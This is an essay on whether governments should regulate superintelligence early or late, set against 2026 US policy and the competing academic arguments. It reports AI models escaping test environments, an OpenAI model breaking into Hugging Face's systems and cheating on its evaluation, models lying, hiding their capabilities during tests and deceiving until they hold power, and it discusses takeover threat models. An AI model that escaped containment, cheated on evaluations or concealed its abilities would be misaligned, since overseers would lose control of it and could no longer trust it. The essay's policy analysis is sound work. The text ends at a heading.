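# When governments should act on superintelligence risk: early rules, late rules and the regulation of present AI

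## The timing question and where governments stand in late 2026

Governments are deciding whether to make rules for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone has built it. A legislature could pass a law this year, but might later find that the law describes the wrong kind of system. It could wait for clearer evidence, but that evidence might come too late to use. Or it could spend this year's session on the AI that people already use at work and at home, and leave superintelligence to future legislators.

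In 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn described superintelligence as a "speculative prospect" in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. Some AI developers now expect it soon. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is near and that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

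A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it loses the label when better models appear. No current frontier model is a superintelligence, but proposals about superintelligence often place duties on the companies that train frontier models, because those companies are the most likely to build one.

A near-term rule is a rule for AI uses or harms that already exist, such as limits on software that ranks job applicants or on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Near-term rules can overlap with rules meant for superintelligence. For example, a duty to report every case in which a model breaks into outside computers would be a near-term rule because such cases have happened, but officials who worry about superintelligence would want the same reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,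 2026) lists four such cases at Anthropic, along with testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI.

### Four kinds of government action

"Regulation" covers at least four kinds of action, and much of the argument about timing is confused because people use the word to mean different ones.

A government can build expertise by hiring people who understand the models, developing its own tests and learning to judge what companies tell it. This binds nobody outside the government. It can also require developers to hand over or publish information about test results, accidents and safety plans, while leaving them free to build and sell what they like. The EU AI Act and some US state laws contain disclosure duties of this sort.

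Licensing and mandatory testing go further, because a developer needs a permit or a passed test before training or releasing a model. Under a prohibition, no developer may proceed, whatever the tests might show. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a prohibition on superintelligence, which Roll Call covered in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

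These actions require different amounts of knowledge. Officials can start hiring engineers without a settled view of what superintelligence will look like. They need a standard that a model can pass or fail before they can issue a licence, and a definition that separates forbidden systems from permitted ones before they can enforce a ban. Someone can therefore consistently support expertise and disclosure today while opposing licensing and prohibition as premature.

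### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of how societies control technology, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a harm, a government has to know about it and be able to change the technology that causes it. Collingridge argued that governments seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at the same time. In a technology's early years, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

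When cars were new and few, for example, people complained about the dust cars raised on unpaved roads, and hardly anyone could have foreseen smog or commuter suburbs. By the time scientists had measured the pollution, millions of people had chosen homes and jobs they could reach only by car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that late control is difficult because people and institutions adapt to a technology, and groups that benefit from its continued use form and obstruct change. On this account, the obstacle is as much political as technical, and it grows with every year of use.

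Both sides of the dispute over superintelligence can cite Collingridge. Those who call rules premature point to how little is known about a technology in its early years, and those who want limits now point to how hard it is to change later. They also disagree about whether AI is like other technologies. For most technologies, late control has been expensive but possible, so a society that waited too long could still correct its mistake. Wang's remark implies that with AI there is a point after which people can no longer impose control at all. If that is right, a government that waits could lose the chance to choose. If it is wrong, late regulation of AI would still be expensive, as it has been for most technologies.

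Collingridge thought governments could still act, and his remedies included keeping options open, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. Keeping options open means avoiding dependence on any single technology. A system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few very large units that rely on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI looks much more like the second kind, because a handful of companies train models in enormous data centres. By Collingridge's standard, that makes it harder to redirect, although it also leaves regulators with fewer companies to oversee.

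### US policy from 2016 to 2026

On 12 October 2016 the Obama White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates science policy. The council's members judged that concern about superintelligent general AI should have little impact on current policy. They also thought that general AI, meaning machines that learn and respond as humans do, was decades away. The judgement was reasonable on that timetable, since officials would have had many years to learn more before deciding anything. But it depends on the timetable, which people like Wang now dispute.

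In 2026 Washington still has no binding rule aimed at superintelligence, which is close to where the council left federal policy, but it pays much closer attention to frontier models. In March the White House (2026) sent Congress legislative recommendations, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and most of its regulatory proposals were for near-term rules. It recommended that Congress require age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, strengthen enforcement against scammers who use AI to impersonate people, and consider protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. The administration also wanted national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and to make plans for any concerns. It advised Congress against creating a new federal body to regulate AI, and it wanted to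 stop the states from regulating AI development at all.

President Trump went further on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for identifying highly capable models and letting developers give the government early access to them. Agencies would develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask the government whether a model in training was likely to qualify. If it did qualify, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

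The order builds expertise inside government and invites companies to submit to testing under a voluntary framework. It explicitly states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. An earlier draft was more demanding, with 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so other dangerous capabilities, such as skill in biology, would not qualify a model.

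Over the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and some company leaders suggested slowing frontier development. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a summit in Washington. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

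*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI on webindia123, quotes much of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (the degree to which a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

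None of this has legal force, and Mascellino noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The outside audit resembles the testing a regulator might demand, but the company picks the auditor and the findings go to its own directors.

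"Over time," the signatories wrote, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law, but they set no date and named no event that would prompt it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei stressed the document was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

### The renaming of AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) confuses the two documents, treating the page with the executives' signatures as part of the order when it belongs to the accord.

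The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" without changing what the term covers. Federal law already defines AI as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. That could change, because Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of the new term, including possible changes to the definition of AI. Wiley Rein expects consequences for several existing laws and warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards.

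Trump has complicated the debate about timing by taking what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, called "an existing term of art" and giving it a far wider meaning. Under a federal memo, a program that sorts job applications now counts as "Super Intelligence", though nobody would call it a superintelligence. If read using the federal definition, a bill to ban superintelligence would appear to ban spam filters as well. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with the frontier models of 2026 and sets no terms for building anything beyond them. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force's recent output includes guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI.

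Usage has not settled. Giella found both terms on the same pages at the State Department and the Department of Energy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. For now, the spelling is the best guide to meaning. The single lower-case word "superintelligence" generally has the older meaning, while "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

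### Three positions

Underneath the vocabulary there are three views of what governments should do, and when.

One position is that rules for superintelligence are premature, so governments should apply existing law, regulate present uses and wait until they can describe the danger they mean to prevent. The Trump administration is closest to this view. In September, Kratsios argued at the UN Security Council against new international structures that could constrain innovation.

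Another view is that governments need to legally ban, pause or cap the development of certain AI systems now, because they may have no chance to do so once superintelligence exists. Sanders, who has called AI a "national emergency", holds this view.

The remaining position is that governments should prepare now and leave stricter rules for later. They would adopt measures that impose little burden and keep stronger action possible, such as disclosure or the tracking of AI chips, and would set in advance the conditions that bring stricter rules into force. This approach has much in common with Amodei's proposals.

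## The case that rules for superintelligence are premature

People who think it is too early to make rules for superintelligence rarely rely on a single claim. Taken together, their case has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is far off, or nobody can define it well enough to regulate it.
2. Legislators who do not know what form it will take will write rules that do not fit it.
3. Early rules would cost the public useful technology and shield the biggest companies from competition.
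4. Governments will still have time to act once they understand the danger.
5. AI already causes harms that people can observe, and existing agencies can regulate those harms and learn from the work.

The argument depends most on its claim about how much time governments will have to respond after the danger becomes clear. If they will have years, waiting does little harm even if the other premises are partly wrong, but if they will have only weeks, badly fitting rules might be better than none.

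### Two groups with the same conclusion

Some people oppose early rules because they fear losing innovation. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has argued for more than a decade that inventors should be free to experiment unless someone can show that serious harm will follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared calls for urgent control of superhuman AI to calling in 1925 for control of aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have worked out how to make a passenger jet safe in 1925, because the turbojet had not yet been invented.

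Both comparisons predate the frontier models of 2026 and depend on people being able to correct a mistake afterwards. Settlers on Mars would see overcrowding coming decades ahead, and investigators could learn from a jet crash because it left the rest of the world intact. Neither comparison will reassure anyone who thinks a single failure with superintelligence could be final.

Other people reach the same conclusion because they fear that governments will neglect the harms AI already causes. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). The Brussels think tank CEPS followed with *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024).

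The two groups that call these rules premature disagree about how to regulate present AI. CEPS praised the EU AI Act for setting concrete rules that apply now, and gave hiring, healthcare and public administration as examples of where AI affects everyday life. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks much of this can be left to existing laws that deal with disasters after they happen (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). A politician who calls rules for superintelligence premature has therefore said little about what the government should do instead.

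### Whether there is anything definite to regulate

The computer scientist Cal Newport states the first premise bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence because nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and because enlarging today's language models will not be enough. The companies' usual answer is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. Newport regards this as a rhetorical crutch that futurists have relied on since the 1960s.

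Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, focuses more on the definition of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti had called in the magazine *Persuasion* for a treaty to ban it. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply in the same magazine, is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Kaplan argues that no test separates a superintelligence from current systems and that nobody can tell which research leads towards one, so the only effective ban would stop all advanced AI research and take today's frontier models off the market. Satellite photographs of data centres would not help inspectors much, since the same building might mine bitcoin or stream films.

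The subtitle is weak if taken literally, since several countries outlawed human reproductive cloning although nobody had cloned a person. But their legislators could describe the forbidden act exactly, and supporters of a superintelligence ban have to answer Kaplan's point about the missing test.

Rules could target a process instead of a level of intelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is near, wrote in a Substack note in September 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, with no people left in the loop, is "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or compute thresholds. A compute threshold is a legal cut-off set by the number of operations used to train a model. An inspector might be able to check whether people still direct a laboratory's research without having to decide how intelligent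 its models are.

Some of the older evidence that superintelligence is distant is now out of date. O'Shaughnessy wrote in 2023 that huge investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off. By 2026 Kaplan, arguing on the same side, was telling his Tesla to take him to the grocery store and trusting it to pick the right one. Progress in AI research has also sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is unimpressed, noting that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

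Faster research need not lead to superintelligence. Kaplan expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all processes do. A programmer can cut a web page's loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but never below zero. This shows that a limit exists, though the limit for AI could be far above human ability. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the idea of superintelligence as charlatanry, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously (*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams, 2026). The first premise is now stronger as an argument about how superintelligence is defined than as an argument about how far away it is.

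### Rules aimed at a moving target

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, welcomed the vote but argued that nobody was ready to write a comprehensive law to replace the moratorium.

Leicht's main example in *A Moving Target* is the EU AI Act. In his account, the drafters began by regulating AI systems according to how people would use them. Developers then turned to general-purpose models, which have no single use, so the drafters added a late provision with compute thresholds and duties to complete before release. Developers later got better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, which the training threshold did not count, and they updated models continually after release. Officials had to make further adjustments through a code of practice. Leicht thinks California's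 SB 1047, a 2024 bill that also relied on compute thresholds, would have had the same trouble if it had become law.

This kind of failure, in which the technology does not develop as a rule's drafters expected, is called misfit. Leicht doubts that legislators can foresee it. They could watch where companies direct their computing power, but the same chips serve almost any method, and nobody could have predicted the shift to longer computation from public records of chip ownership. Or they could wait for effects on jobs and growth, but a new method might raise capabilities overnight, long before the quarterly figures come out.

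A legislature could instead pass a rule with a trigger, so that it takes effect only when a condition fixed in advance is met. Leicht thinks this is elegant in theory but works poorly in practice. If an expert panel decides when the condition is met, companies cannot plan. If a specific test decides, developers can train their models to affect the score or have them hide their capabilities. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

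These arguments count against detailed technical rules much more than against rules in general. Leicht supports incident reporting, whistleblower protection, published safety protocols and outside testing, because they remain useful whichever method prevails. He also concedes that governments might learn that a new method deserves their attention only "once it's already too late". That possibility weakens the case for waiting and has to be weighed against the risk of a badly fitting law. Some ways of defining which models a rule covers are also less fragile than a count of operations. For instance, the cyber threshold in President Trump's June 2026 order does not depend on how developers trained a model.

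### What early rules would cost

Howell objects to applying the precautionary principle to AI. Under this principle, a government allows a new technology only if its makers can show that harm will stay below a set level. This works tolerably for medicines because researchers know roughly who might be harmed and can test doses before a sale. With AI, she says, nobody has a full list of the harms to test for, so precaution can block good uses and guard against dangers that don't exist. Her example is the law that required a man with a flag to walk in front of early cars. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car is easier to control than a horse.

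Compliance also costs money, and a large company can spread that cost over far more sales than a small one. Howell expects heavy rules to leave only the richest firms, shutting out the students and open-source developers who produce many new ideas. O'Shaughnessy, who comes from the other group, makes nearly the same complaint about requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced model.

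The benefits lost to early rules could be very large. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and Kaplan thinks self-driving vehicles could cut the toll by 80 to 90 per cent. He also expects AI to help develop vaccines, possibly including one against all viruses. CEPS also lists lower carbon emissions and better monitoring of infectious disease as potential benefits.

But these benefits do not obviously require superintelligence. Kaplan credits the acceleration that his Stanford colleagues report to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". A rule confined to superintelligence would not affect driving software or vaccine research if officials could tell superintelligence from other AI, which Kaplan denies. So the harm from a ban depends largely on whether someone can write the test he says is missing. Legislators can also exempt small developers, since very few companies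 train frontier models.

Howell's argument from past experience also needs updating. In 2024 she cited a Stanford count of 123 harmful AI incidents during 2023, a tiny fraction of all uses, as a sign that developers had good reasons to police themselves. Such a count is informative about everyday failures but much less so about rare, serious ones, such as the escapes from test environments in 2026.

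### AI as normal technology

The fullest argument that governments will have time comes from two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but expect the effects on society to arrive over decades.

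Their reasoning depends on separating stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them, a process economists call diffusion. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Electric dynamos were common long before they showed up in productivity statistics, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train people to work differently. Progress is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

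Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared catastrophe into two steps: growing capability gives an AI system power over the world, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to align the system's goals with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on keeping power away from the system. An organisation can give an AI only the access it needs for a task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to trust AI systems in stages. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from a shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

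A more capable system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. "AI as Normal Technology" calls this kind of deception an engineering problem and expects AI to help detect it. The paper classes catastrophic misalignment in general as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

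They also made predictions that could count against their view. They wrote that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is hard to refute as it stands. They discount experiments in which an AI talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. By that reasoning, even an AI that raised far more money than professional fundraisers would not clearly prove them wrong.

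### Why precaution might make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning measures that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. These include licences to build models, bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and export controls on chips. They think these measures would fail, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think that attempting them would increase the danger.

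If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in thousands of products, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Only those companies' employees can study the models closely enough to make them safer. Defenders lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers train their own models. A government that has relied on keeping models scarce will be poorly prepared when someone steals one.

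A model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones, because a marketer and a fraudster might request a persuasive email in identical words. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, or, for biological weapons, in checks on who buys dangerous materials. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It includes funding for risk research, technical expertise in government, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and transparency duties for developers, all of which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be.

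Other parts of their programme are a gamble. For now, they would cautiously promote open models and competition among developers, while preparing to change course. They acknowledge that both might make a superintelligence harder to control. But they see no neutral compromise, because a government that centralises AI to contain a superintelligence creates the concentration of power that they most fear.

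They also argue on democratic grounds that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, estimates of catastrophic risk do not settle the matter, because forecasters have neither similar past cases nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

### Have Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds?

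Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis that AI is a normal technology and become more specific about its limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025), they called superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argued that the obstacles to powerful AI lie in the outside world and that better technical design cannot remove them, so they did not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence. But in a footnote they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

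The journalist Derek Thompson then pressed them on safety. He observed that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He accepted their account of the labour market but thought the dangers of AI justified "extraordinary" government action.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan replied that slow diffusion delays the economic effects of AI but not its misuse, since an attacker does not need to reorganise a company first. Their confidence about misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on governments investing in defence, which they admit governments have mostly failed to do. In the meantime, schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk.

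They also defined an intervention as extraordinary if it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Each of these features means the intervention needs stronger justification. By this standard, they were fairly relaxed about voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They even called chip export controls "modest", though they thought such controls could keep dangerous capabilities out of general reach for only a few months.

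Narayanan goes further in a note of September 2026. In 2025 he and Kapoor had endorsed regulating the use of AI more than its development, with exceptions such as transparency. He now thinks a fully closed research loop is suitable to regulate, even though it happens during development, before any customer is involved. He still sees no intelligence explosion coming. Even if AI completes every task that people can specify, he expects humans to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he considers that bottleneck essential for staying in control. The change in his position is narrow, but he now accepts that at least one danger may need a rule before deployment.

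### Whether there will be time

An incident in 2026 tested the normal-technology argument. During a security evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kaplan finds the episode reassuring. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced attacks, and the model showed no goals of its own. It cheated on the evaluation, reported its results and stopped.

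OpenAI's model did harm before the company had deployed it, with no goal other than the one it had been given. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies fixed the flaws, which is how resilience should work. The episode shows that a model can be dangerous before deployment, but not whether ordinary defences would hold against a much more capable one.

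Critics also doubt that a slow start means the whole process will be slow. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts much of the case against nonproliferation but thinks its opponents stop their argument too soon. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster often runs on a laptop a couple of years later. She would treat that interval as an "adaptation buffer" in which to build defences. On this view, governments have some time to prepare, but it is already running out.

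### Present harms and the charge of distraction

The last premise supports acting on the harms of present AI instead. People already lose jobs, privacy and benefits because of automated systems, and officials can investigate those cases. O'Shaughnessy worried that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from them. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any then available, while companies faced few demands about the products they were already selling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy also feared that civil rights groups and poorer countries would be left out of the discussion once AI became a matter for the National Security Council and the G7.

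Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" the policy conversation in September 2026, and counts at least one such episode a year since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects a motive behind such fears, because technology leaders promote the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it.

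CEPS objects to how longtermism, the philosophy that gives priority to improving the far future, weighs future harms. Policymakers usually discount future effects, partly because those effects may never happen. With a discount rate *r*, a harm *H* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3% a year, a harm of €1 billion in 50 years counts as about €228 million. CEPS says that longtermists in effect set the rate at zero, so that a remote catastrophe outweighs everything else. But this objection is strong only if the catastrophe is remote. The same harm in five years counts as about €863 million, so people who expect superintelligence that soon can worry about it without being longtermists.

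The distraction argument also assumes that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Survey experiments have found little sign of this among the public, but the finding may not apply to legislators, who have less time and face more lobbying. The EU AI Act complicates CEPS's argument because it both regulates hiring software and sets duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing law, with modifications, can deal with AI sector by sector. He cites both Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in support. Khan did write that AI is not exempt from existing laws, but she wanted them enforced "alongside" any new efforts, so she supports his argument less than he suggests.

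Self-driving cars are the best example of learning by regulating. State and federal officials set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival, in large part because its licence was revoked. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the companies' algorithms caused and regulators have moved slowly. Agencies learn quickly when they can see a harm and trace it to one product, but they can do neither when a model hides its abilities during a test.

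## The case for binding limits before superintelligence exists

A binding limit is a legal ban, pause or cap on developing certain AI systems. Supporters want one in force before anyone builds a superintelligence. Regulators learned to handle self-driving cars partly from crashes, but supporters think governments could not learn about superintelligence this way, because the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

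Supporters of early binding limits argue that the harm could be permanent, that nobody may be able to contain a dangerous system once a developer has trained it, and that preventing its training gets harder every year. If all of this is right, a government that waits for proof of the danger may no longer be able to act by the time it has that proof.

### Why supporters would not wait for proof

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that AI might destabilise economies, help someone design a virus or keep a police state in power. They think humanity would probably survive all of these. But if AI systems permanently took power away from people, nobody would be able to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues think human extinction would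 plausibly follow, perhaps as a side effect of systems pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

They expect developers to have trouble preventing this because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and no engineer can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Users can still trick models into producing what their developers tried to rule out, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. Scher and colleagues argue that developers who cannot solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder one in time, though they admit that they do not fully defend this step.

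The case for a ban does not depend on catastrophe being certain. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI is built that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy. But Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, even a 1% chance of extinction would justify strict precautions.

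### Why limits on training are easier than limits on use

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the fullest argument that restraint gets harder with time. Peter Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the treaty proposal, so the two papers are not independent.

He calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to develop a model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. Under this definition, a model that automates AI research counts as dangerous even if it could not hurt anyone itself.

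Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but they can run the finished model on a few. Inspectors trying to prevent training therefore have to watch a small number of enormous buildings. They would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run an existing model to prevent its use.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company destroyed every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

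This contrast between training and use reflects how developers build AI today. If a model could become dangerous just by computing for longer when it answers, governments would have to monitor use as well. That computation might still require a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

### How governments could lose the means of restraint

According to Barnett, a government that later decided to stop frontier development would need a cap on the computing used in training, large clusters gathered into monitored data centres, records of where new chips go, restrictions on some research, and a way for rival states to check one another. He identifies 15 ways governments could lose these things, sorts them into four groups and grades how reversible each one is.

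| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Eroding compute thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computation during use | Training spread across many sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing models that run autonomously | | |
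| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Governments are best placed today to enforce limits on hardware. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and states that foresee a ban might stockpile them. Enforcement depends on the absolute number of untracked chips. Even if 95% of chips stayed in monitored buildings, the rest might be enough to train a dangerous model.

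Compute thresholds become less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous model that now takes 100 times as many operations to train as the law allows would fit under the cap in a little over four years at the slow end of the range and a little over one year at the fast end. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and monitor ever smaller clusters. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip, this kind of control would probably become infeasible.

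The political obstacles include an economy that comes to depend on AI, companies with more money for lobbying, and a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. A war between the two countries could rule out a treaty for years and increase the pressure on both to build more advanced AI.

Every pathway in the dangerous-model group is almost impossible to reverse, as are two of the four ways in which thresholds erode. By contrast, three of the five political pathways are reversible. This is plausible, since a government can change its policy on inspections but cannot withdraw an algorithm that is already widely known. One pathway can also lead to another. According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 can directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

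The grades are his own judgements, without probabilities or dates. He also concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. No one can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict a model's exact capabilities before training it. He infers from this uncertainty that governments should act early.

But he recommends early steps short of a ban: governments should track chips, keep chip production in few hands, develop monitoring technology, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start talks between Washington and Beijing. He writes that these steps "do not constitute a halt on AI development". To use his paper to argue for a ban today, a supporter has to add that some company may train a dangerous model before governments use the option to halt development that these steps preserve.

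### What supporters propose

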